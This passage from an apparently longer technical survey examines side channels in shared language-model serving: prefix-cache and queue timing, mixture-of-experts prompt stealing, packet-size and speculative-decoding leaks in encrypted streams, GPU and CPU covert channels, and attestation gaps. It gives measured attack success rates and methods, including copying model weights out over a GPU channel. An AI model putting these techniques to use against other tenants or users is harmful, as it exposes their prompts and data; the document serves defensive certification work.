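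Sun and Xiao also tried it on a retrieval system, which looks up passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The attacker had to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first for a victim. It was right 97% of the time on an idle engine and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. The attacker had the unusual advantage of knowing when the victim would ask.

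At 75% of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. The step counting still worked, but the engine had often evicted the victim's text before the probe arrived. At 90% of capacity and above, the attacker's requests combined with everyone else's overloaded the engine. A certifier can't rely on evictions to limit the leak, because they won't happen in time if the provider keeps cached text for a fixed period, as some may promise to do.

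### Several machines, and other limits

Large providers run many copies of an engine, each with its own cache, behind a router. If the router sends requests to the machine that already holds their prefix, it also sends the attacker's probe to the machine that holds the victim's text. The following table gives the advantages Sun and Xiao measured for a 1,024-token secret under the replayed Azure traffic.

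| Machines and routing | At a quarter of capacity | At half of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two, router follows the cache | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four, router follows the cache | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two in rotation, one probe | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four in rotation, one probe | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two in rotation, one probe per machine | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Four in rotation, one probe per machine | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The leak holds up better with longer secrets. With a 4,096-token secret and a cache-aware router, the attacker's advantage stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 on both two and four machines.

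Sending requests to each machine in turn seems to offer some protection, but it reduces the cache's benefit by the same share. If each request goes to one of *N* machines at random, a probe and an honest user's request that could reuse the cached text each have a 1/*N* chance of reaching the machine that holds it. After *i* tries, the chance of having reached that machine at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*i* for both, or 68% with four machines and four tries.

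Short secrets are much harder to detect on a loaded engine, because the attacker has to notice a small change in a large step. With a budget of 2,048 tokens per step, Sun and Xiao could detect cache hits of about 144 tokens or more with the requests they used. They calculate that other request lengths might lower this limit to about 34 tokens, but no further, so an attacker can read single 16-token blocks only on an idle engine. On a GPU where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token secret was at most 0.45. A 70-billion-parameter model leaked long texts almost perfectly at loads up to a quarter of capacity, but the advantage fell to about 0.45 at half capacity.

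The attack also tests only membership, and the experiments don't show that queued requests could reveal an unknown prompt word by word. Sun and Xiao measured no deployed service and don't know any provider's step budget or routing. Their results show that widely used engines leak in this way when strangers share a cache, but not that a particular company's service does. A provider that salts its cache by account closes this route between accounts.

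### Signals other than a faster answer

A certifier who looks only for requests that speed up will miss some cache leaks. Hybrid models combine ordinary attention, which stores keys and values for every token, with linear attention, which condenses everything so far into a running state. In one such model on vLLM, Sun and Xiao found that another account's cached text could slow a request down. The engine splits the request's prefill at the end of the prefix that the other account has cached, so that it can save the running state. This adds 11 to 25 ms even if the request reuses nothing, and in their tests the times with and without the other account's text didn't overlap.

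Memory pressure also leaks information between customers. PromptPeek's attacker checks whether its own earlier guesses are still cached and, if they are gone, concludes that the victim's older prompt is gone too. The same check reveals roughly how much other tenants have sent. Separate cache keys don't prevent this, because tenants with different keys still take blocks from the same pool. Sun and Xiao mention an attack by Wang and colleagues in which the attacker infers how full the shared memory is from the time gaps between its own output tokens. Wang and colleagues used this to time a denial-of-service attack, not to read anyone's prompt. A claim that protects only the content of prompts may permit such leaks, but one that covers a cooperating sender must include them, because that sender can fill the memory on purpose.

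### When requests in a batch affect each other's answers

Sharing a batch can change what the model writes as well as how fast it writes. Mixture-of-experts models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In one scheme, expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it from the entire batch. With *B* requests of *L* tokens each and *N* experts, an expert takes

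K = B × L × γ / N

tokens, where γ is the average number of experts per token. For example, with eight requests of 32 tokens, eight experts and γ = 2, each expert takes 64 of the 256 tokens and skips the rest. Whether an expert processes one customer's token therefore depends on what the other customers in the batch have written.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this competition. Suppose the attacker's guess and the victim's secret token compete for the last place at an expert. If the tokens differ, the one with the higher score gets the place, whatever their order in the batch. If they are the same token after the same preceding text, their scores are equal, and the tested software gives the place to whichever comes first. The attacker runs the batch twice, with the two requests in opposite order. If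 the attacker's output changes, the guess was correct. The attack doesn't rely on timing, so releasing every answer on a fixed schedule would not stop it.

Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words completely, using about 100 queries to the target model per character. But they assumed a very powerful attacker who had a copy of the model's weights, decided where each request went in the batch, and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside the attacker's own. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model, and changed its router to expert choice. They also rounded the router's weights to five digits so that ties would occur, and limited the guesses to 26 letters and the space.

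Scaling up the attack would be difficult because the attacker has to consider the possible routes of a token through the experts to interpret the output. A model with *D* layers and *N* experts per layer has 2^(*DN*) possible routes. Two layers with eight experts each give 65,536 routes, but 32 such layers would give 2²⁵⁶. An attacker who only wants to confirm a complete guess avoids this search and needs two queries.

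The experiment shows that the channel exists, but not that anyone could use it against a commercial service. A certifier mainly needs to know whether the model's routing lets tokens from different requests compete for limited places in its experts. If the router picks experts for each token separately and every expert processes all the tokens sent to it, tokens don't compete. Step times would still depend on content, which is why Sun and Xiao's proofs don't cover these models.

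Even without expert routing, one request in a batch can affect another's output through rounding. Yona and colleagues write that it can't affect the other's computation, which is true of the mathematics, but computers round their results. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two fours first gives 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of addition, which batching can change. If two next words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

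In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that a model's answers to the same input vary mainly because the load, and with it the batch size, varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). It rejected the common explanation that the parallel threads of a GPU, which finish in an unpredictable order, are to blame. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that most of a model's GPU routines, called kernels, give exactly the same result every time for the same input. But many kernels are not batch-invariant, which means the result for one request can depend on how many others the kernel processes with it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a kernel splits its sums into different pieces for different batch sizes, and so adds the numbers in a different order.

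A tenant who repeatedly sends the same prompt with the random choices fixed can therefore infer from a changed answer that the batch has changed. This reveals something about the load but not directly about anyone's text. A cooperating sender could signal to the tenant by filling and emptying the batch. Neither Thinking Machines nor LMSYS measured how much information could pass this way, because they wanted reproducible results rather than secrecy. A cache hit also changes how many tokens the engine computes together, so in principle the wording of an answer could depend on whether someone else had cached the prompt, even if the provider had hidden every difference in timing and billing.

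Batch-invariant kernels remove this dependence. They add up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size, for instance by always splitting a long sum into pieces of the same length. Thinking Machines published kernels for the main operations and demonstrated them with Qwen3-8B on vLLM. LMSYS then used them to build a deterministic mode for SGLang, which it develops.

In 2026 batch invariance is available but not standard. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that operators have to switch on. It runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, though according to an earlier edition of the guide it required NVIDIA's H or B series. A version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips also offers it. The developers have verified it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They warn that it may reduce performance, and that results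 can still vary for some models split across several GPUs if the tensors have unusual sizes. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* lists prefix caching and speculative decoding as remaining work, under "nice to have". An operator may therefore have to give up the prefix cache to get invariant answers.

Sun and Xiao write that vLLM 0.26, the version they tested, lacks batch-invariant kernels. This seems to contradict the guide, unless they mean the default settings. Even turning the feature on may not make a model batch-invariant. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first version of the feature and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed batch invariance. A certificate that depends on batch invariance needs a test on the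 exact model, GPU and software version in use.

### An inventory of shared resources

The table lists the channels between tenants for a certifier to check. "Same cache" means the observer's requests can reuse the victim's entries, either because the cache has no salt or because the two share an account.

| Shared resource | What varies | Who sees it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Time to first token | Tenants with the same cache | Song and colleagues recovered parts of prompts on a local system and identified documents through a commercial service |
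| Prefix cache with a scheduler that favors hits | Order of responses | Tenants with the same cache | Wu and colleagues recovered whole prompts on a local system |
| Semantic cache | Response time, and possibly the answer itself | Users of the same application | Song and colleagues detected names and illnesses on a local system |
| Queue behind a cache hit | Timing of later and already running requests | Tenants on the same engine, if a probe can hit | Sun and Xiao measured advantages of 0.98 or more under replayed traffic |
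| Saved state in hybrid models | Extra delay without a hit | Tenants with the same cache | Sun and Xiao measured 11 to 25 ms on one model |
| Memory for cached blocks | Whether the tenant's own entries survive | Any tenant on the same engine | Wu and colleagues used evictions to follow the state of the cache |
| Limited places at an expert | The model's output | A tenant in the same batch | Yona and colleagues recovered words from a modified two-layer model, with the weights and control of the batch |
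| Kernels that are not batch-invariant | Rounding, and sometimes the text | Any tenant in the same batch | LMSYS describes varying answers; neither it nor Thinking Machines demonstrated an attack |

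## Finding leaks in the encrypted stream

A provider could give every customer a separate machine and still reveal a customer's conversations to someone on that customer's Wi-Fi who records the encrypted packets.

### Reading token lengths from packet sizes

Traffic to AI services normally uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https". McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation between a message's size before and after encryption:

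size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

Some ciphers round a message's size up to a multiple of 16 bytes, but common ones such as ChaCha20 and AES-GCM do not, so an observer can work out the message's length from the encrypted traffic. If a service sent each answer in one piece, this would reveal little more than the answer's total length. A service that streams each token in its own packet also reveals the length of each token.

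Cloudflare, an internet company that also serves AI models, showed how packet sizes reveal token lengths, using the request "tell me something about portugal". The first packet of the answer contained the token "Port" and was 95 bytes long. The second contained "ug" and was 93 bytes long. Each packet was 91 bytes plus the number of letters in its token, so an observer who knows the format can subtract 91 from each packet's size to get the token lengths: 4, 2 and so on.

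Roy Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University discovered the attack and reported it to Cloudflare, which described it in March 2024. They trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. Many sentences fit the same lengths, but far fewer of them sound like an AI assistant. Under ideal conditions, the researchers reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied considerably with the model and the response. The attacker also can't check a reconstruction against the real text, and so can't tell a nearly perfect sentence from one in which only the conjunctions are right.

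Cloudflare responded by adding a field named "p" to every streamed message and filling it with a string of random length. In its published example, the token " a" comes with 29 characters of padding and " southern" with two, so the shorter token has the longer packet. This kind of padding hides the length of a token but does not change the number or timing of packets.

### Recognizing a topic

An observer can learn what a conversation is about without reconstructing any sentences. McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, trained classifiers to detect one topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions to test the classifiers on wordings that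 weren't in the training data.

Each classifier's score is its precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of target conversations that it flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 46% because nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. In the paper's detailed results, scores reached at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models and at least 97% for 17, although the paper's text says 17 models reached 98%. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

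In real surveillance, a much smaller share of conversations would be on the target topic, so even a high score can leave most flagged conversations as false alarms. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o scored 90%, but with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, only about 1% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic, even with a threshold strict enough to catch only the clearest 5% of targets. The risk looks much higher for 17 other models, where an attacker could find an estimated fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

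The finding of no false alarms rests on a small sample. For several models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce this drop. That was probably the size of the test set, since 2,340 is a fifth of 11,716. With no false alarms in 2,340 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 13 per 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, if an attacker caught a fifth of the targets, only about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be real targets. Repeated trials with different test questions add some evidence, but 100% precision is the most pessimistic reading for users. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that these figures are projections.

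The experiment covered a single topic, and the comparison questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. An attacker could do better than these results, since accuracy kept improving with more training data, and McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions rather than whole conversations.

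The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any provider made changes. OpenAI and xAI responded in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length, Microsoft adopted the same method for its Azure cloud, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Other providers declined to change anything or never answered.

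On Azure's GPT-4o mini, the padding reduced a classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. That may be true for rare topics, because precision falls quickly when targets are scarce, but McDonald and Bar Or don't report the precision at 10,000 to one after padding. *NetEcho* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the defenses in seven mainstream deployments are ineffective, and claims an average success rate of 95% at recovering both prompts and responses. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes NetEcho's method as probing the service in advance and matching the recorded traffic to text. Before using the 95% figure, a certifier has to check how closely a recovered conversation must match the original to count as a success.

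### How speculative decoding reaches the wire

Even if every token had the same length, an observer could learn something from how many tokens arrive together. In speculative decoding, the large model checks all the drafted tokens in one pass and accepts them until it rejects one. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) explains that each cycle also yields one token from the large model itself, either a replacement for the rejected token or an extra one at the end.

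When the engine samples its tokens at random, the average probability of accepting a drafted token is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. Suppose the engine drafts four tokens and accepts each with probability *a* if it accepted those before it. A cycle then produces on average

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

tokens. With *a* = 0.95, as for a passage that is easy to predict, this is 4.5 tokens. With *a* = 0.3 it is 1.4. If the server puts all the tokens from one cycle in the same packet, the packet's size shows roughly how many there were. If it sends them separately, they arrive in a quick burst followed by a pause, and the observer can count them that way.

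Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, looked for this effect in commercial models by timing the first 100 tokens of easy and hard answers. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview version released a few months later was 10% faster on the easy answers, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on them. They couldn't tell which technique OpenAI was using, but an attacker wouldn't need to know that to exploit the timing difference.

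In their first attack on Claude 3 Opus, they could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from one for 50 random numbers only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes grouped several tokens in one packet, which obscured their timing. However, each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many it contained. After using the sizes to correct for the grouping, they told the two requests apart every time.

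Choosing between two known prompts is easy. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used timing and size to distinguish medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. They identified which of ten languages an answer was in about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Timing patterns change when providers update their systems. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, so an attacker has to keep collecting new examples, and a certifier's measurements also go out of date.

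Packet sizes give a steadier signal than timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran a small Llama model on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user and recorded the encrypted traffic. The attacker knew that the user would ask one of 50 medical questions and had recorded the traffic for each question 30 times beforehand. When the model's output varied little between runs, the attacker identified the right question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from timing alone, compared with 2% for random guessing. Accuracy from packet sizes fell to 24% when the output was more random. Simulated heavy load reduced the best accuracy from timing to 6.4% but did not change packet sizes.

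In local tests of three other drafting methods, Wei and colleagues' attack was 91% to 100% accurate when they knew the exact wording of the questions, but at most 40% accurate when the user rephrased them. Padding every token to the same length did not stop the attack. At low randomness, it still identified the right question in 40 to 50% of cases with one method and in about 80% with another. The random padding that providers have added may have the same weakness. In Cloudflare's example, the longest padding is 37 characters, while a second token in the same packet would add another wrapper of about 91 bytes, so an observer could probably still count the tokens.

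The drafting method can also leak data to ordinary users of the service. REST, one of the tested methods, drafts tokens by looking up similar text in a datastore, which an operator might fill with earlier customers' conversations. When several tokens come back at once, the user knows that this sequence of tokens is in the datastore. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a datastore of 120,000 public conversations. A certifier therefore has to treat any shared drafting datastore as a channel between customers, like a shared cache.

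A cooperating sender could use speculative decoding to send data. Jones and colleagues found short strings of text that, when added to a document, make the large model reject more drafts. In the strongest case, the model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. They wanted to drive up the victim's costs, and they needed a copy of the model to find the strings. But a planted program that adds such a string to only some requests would change the timing of the answers, and someone watching the network could read the changes as bits.

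### The length of the answer

An answer's total length is visible without any analysis of individual packets. The observer can add up their sizes or time the whole response, which takes roughly

time to first token + (number of output tokens × time per token).

In the earlier insurer example, the model answers "no" in one token but explains "yes" in 400. If the service takes 20 ms per token, the "yes" takes about eight seconds longer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie studied this leak in 2024 and found, according to McDonald and Bar Or, that the number of output tokens can reveal the language of a translation or the category a model assigns to a text. This attack needs only the total time, so it also works on answers that the service doesn't stream.

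Length probably contributes to other attacks too. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own servers. With the model held fixed, they identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as summarizing or programming, with an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 17% by chance. They say this is largely because the category affects how much the model writes and for how long. Each category had only ten prompts, repeated 100 times on every model, so real users' more varied questions may be harder to classify.

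The same group also recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents and identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. Agents send many requests per task, and an observer can also see the number and spacing of these requests. The tasks were still recognizable from a single agent's traffic, so hiding most of a team's connections would not conceal the task.

### What the fixes leave visible

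*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines security against the network observer by indistinguishability, much as the two-world definition does for tenants. Most available fixes are partial by this standard. The table lists what each fix leaves visible and how much overhead it adds. The percentages from McDonald and Bar Or are classifier scores, while those from Wei and colleagues are rates of identifying a question from a set of 50.

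| Fix | Still visible | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Number and timing of packets, approximate total size | McDonald and Bar Or: 97.5% to 92.9%. Wei and colleagues: 49–100% to 4–27% | Five to eight times as many bytes of text in Wei and colleagues' test |
| Fixed-size packets | Number and timing of packets | Wei and colleagues: 49–100% to 2–3% | 230 times as many bytes of text |
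| Grouping tokens | Total size and duration, size and timing of each group | McDonald and Bar Or, groups of five: 98.2% to 94.8%. Wei and colleagues, groups of 20 cycles: 49–100% to 9–52% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy packets at random times | Duration, and partly size and timing | McDonald and Bar Or: 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Fixed-size packets at a constant rate | Start and end of the stream | None of these studies tested it on a language model | More than double the bandwidth in earlier systems |

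Random padding adds little overhead and requires no changes from customers, which probably explains why several providers chose it. But it protects less when an application produces the same answer many times, because an observer can average the packet sizes and the random part gradually cancels out.

Fixed-size packets don't have this problem. The 230-fold increase in size overstates the overhead, because Wei and colleagues counted only the text and left out the wrapper around it. They also allowed 1,024 bytes per packet, enough for engines that accept as many as 128 tokens at once. With Cloudflare's 91-byte wrapper, a 95-byte packet would grow to 1,115 bytes, about a twelvefold increase. An engine that drafts only four tokens could use much smaller packets. The near-perfect result in the table applies to a classifier that looked at packet sizes, and an observer would still learn something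 by counting or timing the packets.

The effect of grouping tokens varies widely between services. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, groups of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models they tried, but had little effect on GPT-4o mini, for reasons they couldn't explain. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% against them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and the attack scored 83.5%, with a precision below 1% for rare topics. Larger groups also make users wait longer between pieces of text. At 20 ms per token, 55 tokens take 1.1 seconds. Sending the whole answer at once, as Microsoft suggests to worried users, hides the sequence of sizes but not the total size.

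Dummy packets don't slow the text, but their effect was just as uneven. They lowered a size-only classifier's score from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and didn't change it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Constant-rate release is the only fix in the table that completely hides the rhythm of the answer. The server sends packets of the same size at fixed intervals and fills them with meaningless bytes when it has no text to send. The schedule has to cover the whole stream. Some designs delay only the first token to defend against other tenants, but Yan and Zhang warn that this is unsafe for streaming because the model keeps producing tokens during the delay.

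*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that earlier constant-rate systems needed more than 100% extra bandwidth and calls them impractical. It argues that zero leakage is unattainable in systems that put efficiency first. This doesn't rule out zero leakage for a provider willing to use more bandwidth, and text needs little of it. Suppose a server sends 20 packets of 300 bytes per second and always keeps the stream open for a minute. Every answer that fits into the minute then takes 360 kB, compared with about 38 kB for 400 tokens in Cloudflare's original format. That is about nine times as much data, but still less than many photographs. The user doesn't have to wait the full minute, since the client can decrypt the packets and show the finished answer right away. The GPU can move on to other work while the server sends the remaining empty packets.

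Longer answers need longer streams, so when a stream ends reveals something about the answer's length. A provider can limit this leak by allowing only a few durations. If streams may last only 15, 30, 60 or 120 seconds, the ending reveals at most two bits per answer, even if the sender cooperates with the observer. A certifier can state and check such a limit much more easily than one for random padding. For providers that find a fully constant rate too expensive, McDonald and Bar Or mention NetShaper, a system that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any secret can change the probability of what an observer sees, and lets the operator trade privacy against overhead.

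These fixes all apply to the provider's answers, but the user's request also crosses the network, and its size reveals the approximate length of the prompt. An observer can therefore tell a pasted contract from a one-line question. Only the software on the customer's side can pad the request, so a provider that doesn't control this software can't promise to hide the prompt's length. The provider also can't hide when the customer sends requests, or how many.

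## Finding leaks in shared hardware and confidential computing

Fixing the serving engine and the network stream leaves the underlying hardware unchanged. Two programs on the same machine can slow each other down by competing for the same circuits, even if neither can read the other's memory.

On a CPU, programs share caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), the bandwidth to main memory and the links between processors. They also share a power budget. The chip lowers its clock speed under load and turns off idle units, which take a moment to restart, so a program's speed can reveal what ran just before it. GPU programs share hardware in similar ways. A data-center GPU can contain a hundred or more small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own fast memory, but they all share a cache and the GPU's main memory. Several GPUs in one server may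 also share links to each other and to the CPU's memory.

A customer who only sends prompts can't easily use these channels, because the serving engine decides what the GPU runs. They matter more when someone else's program runs on the same hardware. For example, a cloud provider might rent one part of a GPU to an AI service and another part to a stranger. A tampered library inside the service could then signal to the stranger's program.

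### Channels between GPU programs

NVIDIA offers several ways to run more than one program on a GPU. With its Multi-Process Service (MPS), programs run side by side and can share an SM. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the GPU into partitions, each with its own SMs and its own share of the cache and memory.

Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, studied the circuits through which an SM reads and writes memory. An SM's fast memory consists of 32 banks. When threads want different words from the same bank, the hardware serves them one after another. On the A100 and H100, if the busiest bank has to deliver *b* different words, the access takes

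2(*b* − 1)

extra cycles. A group of 32 threads that all need the same bank therefore waits 62 cycles longer than a group that spreads its requests over all 32. A sender can create such conflicts to signal a one and avoid them to signal a zero, while a receiver on the same SM times its own memory accesses.

Han and Talbot used this kind of competition to send 20 megabits per second between two programs under MPS on the V100, an older GPU, and 44 on the H100. At the higher rate, a planted program could copy out the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 16 GB, in roughly 50 minutes. The rate rose with each of the three GPU generations they tested, so a certifier can't reuse an old measurement for new hardware. They also recovered a complete AES-128 key from a program that wasn't cooperating, but they timed the encryption directly, which another tenant usually can't do.

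MIG should block this channel because its partitions don't share SMs, but Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) showed in *PAGE404* that the partitions share other parts. They examined NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU with a GPU that can work directly on data in the CPU's memory. Hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each region of that memory. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the page (a 64 KB block) into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

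All MIG partitions share one pool of counters. To test this, Nazaraliyev and colleagues had one program access a page 254 times and then stop. A second program, in another partition, then accessed several hundred pages of its own. When the first program made its last two accesses, its page often failed to move because the hardware had reassigned the page's counter. The pool ran out at about 360 to 380 pages, though without a sharp cutoff.

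A sender can signal by taking over the receiver's counters or leaving them alone. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and 15,500 with about 5% errors when the sender used two groups of counters at once. A second channel used the GPU driver, which all the partitions also share. When one tenant launches work, the driver takes longer to move another tenant's pages. This channel carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors.

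Delays in the driver also leak information about a neighbor that isn't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used them to identify which of several language models a neighbor was running, with about 90% accuracy, and to estimate the number of tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. These measurements don't reveal the text, but they would break a promise to hide the length of a prompt.

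NVIDIA acknowledged the results but doesn't consider them a security issue, arguing that the leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed link between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require tenants to share an NVLink connection. The argument about coarse-grained leakage also doesn't apply to a cooperating sender, who can send a 128-bit key in about 15 milliseconds at 8,500 bits per second.

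Giving each customer a whole GPU removes these channels but leaves others. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a covert channel carrying up to 70.6 kilobits per second, with a 4.8% error rate, between GPUs connected by NVLink on a Google Cloud machine. The sender and receiver ran in the same virtual machine, so the result doesn't show that separate customers could do the same.

GPUs also compete for the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one GPU sent bursts of data to this memory to signal a one and stayed quiet to signal a zero. A program on another GPU read the signal by timing its own transfers. At 20 bits per second, it received one 512-bit message without errors and three later messages with error rates of 1% to 2%. The error rate was 0.5% for one message at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100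 bits per second. By Millen's formula, these error rates leave capacities of about 48 and 56 bits per second, so doubling the speed gained little.

The receiver got about half the bits wrong in that study's first transmission, no better than guessing, because the system needed to warm up. A certifier who had stopped testing after that transmission would have reported that there was no channel.

The highest measured rates are 44 million bits per second on a shared SM, about 70,600 between GPUs connected by NVLink, 15,500 between MIG partitions and about 50 between GPUs through the server's main memory. These are lower limits on the channels' capacity, since a better sender and receiver might achieve more. Even the slowest channel can carry a cryptographic key in a few seconds, so a certifier who accepts it needs to justify an upper limit on its capacity.

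### Reading text from the CPU's cache

Channels through the CPU can reveal the text itself, even if nobody cooperates with the attacker. A language model starts processing each token by looking up its row of numbers in a large table. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *I Know What You Said* that a program on the same computer can tell which rows the model used.

The attack relies on the operating system keeping only one copy of a file in memory when two programs open it. The spy opens the model file, which contains the table, and removes a row from the CPU's cache. A little later, it measures how long that row takes to load. If the row loads quickly, another program has just used it. The spy repeats this for every token in the vocabulary.

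During decode, each output token goes back into the model as the next input, so the spy sees the answer in the right order. Prefill scrambles the order in which the spy sees the prompt's tokens. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct errors in the answer and another to put the prompt's tokens back in order.

On ordinary desktop computers running five open models, recovered answers differed from the originals by an average of 5.2%, measured in character edits, and recovered prompts differed by 17.3%. Long prompts were much harder to recover. At about 180 to 210 tokens, the recovered text was only about a third similar to the original by the same measure.

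Gao and colleagues also report a success rate of 99.9% for prompts, but the recovered text only has to be similar in meaning to the original. In one comparison, their reconstruction model had a success rate of 99.7% with the prompt's cache data and 95.8% with only the recovered answer, because many answers reveal what the question was.

The attack worked on all ten popular programs tested when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine of them when a GPU did most of the computation, because those nine still did the table lookup on the CPU. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that depends less on the victim's software setup. It monitors the library that turns tokens back into text, so moving the table to the GPU shouldn't stop it. Serving engines such as vLLM also do this conversion on the CPU.

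The spy in Gao and colleagues' attack needs to run code on the victim's machine and share the model file's memory, for example by opening the same file. A provider can keep other customers' programs off its serving machines, or load a separate copy of the model for each program. Separate copies made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies of the engine ran. They don't help if the operating system later merges identical pages to save memory. Some Intel server CPUs can reserve part of the cache for one program, which blocks attacks through the shared part.

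### How attestation works

The operator of a machine can run any software next to the model, so a customer who doesn't trust the operator needs a trusted execution environment. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator can't read. Intel's TDX serves the same purpose, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the model's computations. Irregular, a security company that wrote a paper on the subject with Anthropic, explains that the model still computes on unencrypted data inside the environment.

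The customer also needs evidence that the right software is running there. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarizes users' messages on Meta's servers, is an example of how attestation provides this evidence and where it can fail. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch, and Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. The attestation process has six steps.

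1. The provider builds its server software and publishes the software's hash, or fingerprint, in a public log. Outsiders can learn most from this if they can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. They couldn't fully do so for WhatsApp, even after Meta's fixes.
2. When the protected machine starts, its processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
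3. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, its own firmware version and a fingerprint of the encryption key for the connection. The signing key belongs to that chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms this.
4. The statement also has to include a random number that the customer's device has just sent. WhatsApp's first version left this out. An attacker who broke into the machine once could therefore have reused the old statement and its keys indefinitely, as Trail of Bits explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).
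5. The protected machine checks a similar statement from its GPU. WhatsApp's machines didn't do this at first, so a rogue device could have posed as a GPU in confidential mode and recorded everything.
6. The customer's device checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, and looks up the measurement in the public log. Only then does it send the messages, encrypted for that machine.

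Meta added the missing random number and GPU check. It also corrected a flaw that let a machine report newer security patches than it had.

### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code keeps data confidential. If the attested serving engine shares its prefix cache among all customers, one customer can use response times to detect cache hits on another's prompts. A customer's device would still find the expected fingerprint, because the leak is in the software that the fingerprint identifies.

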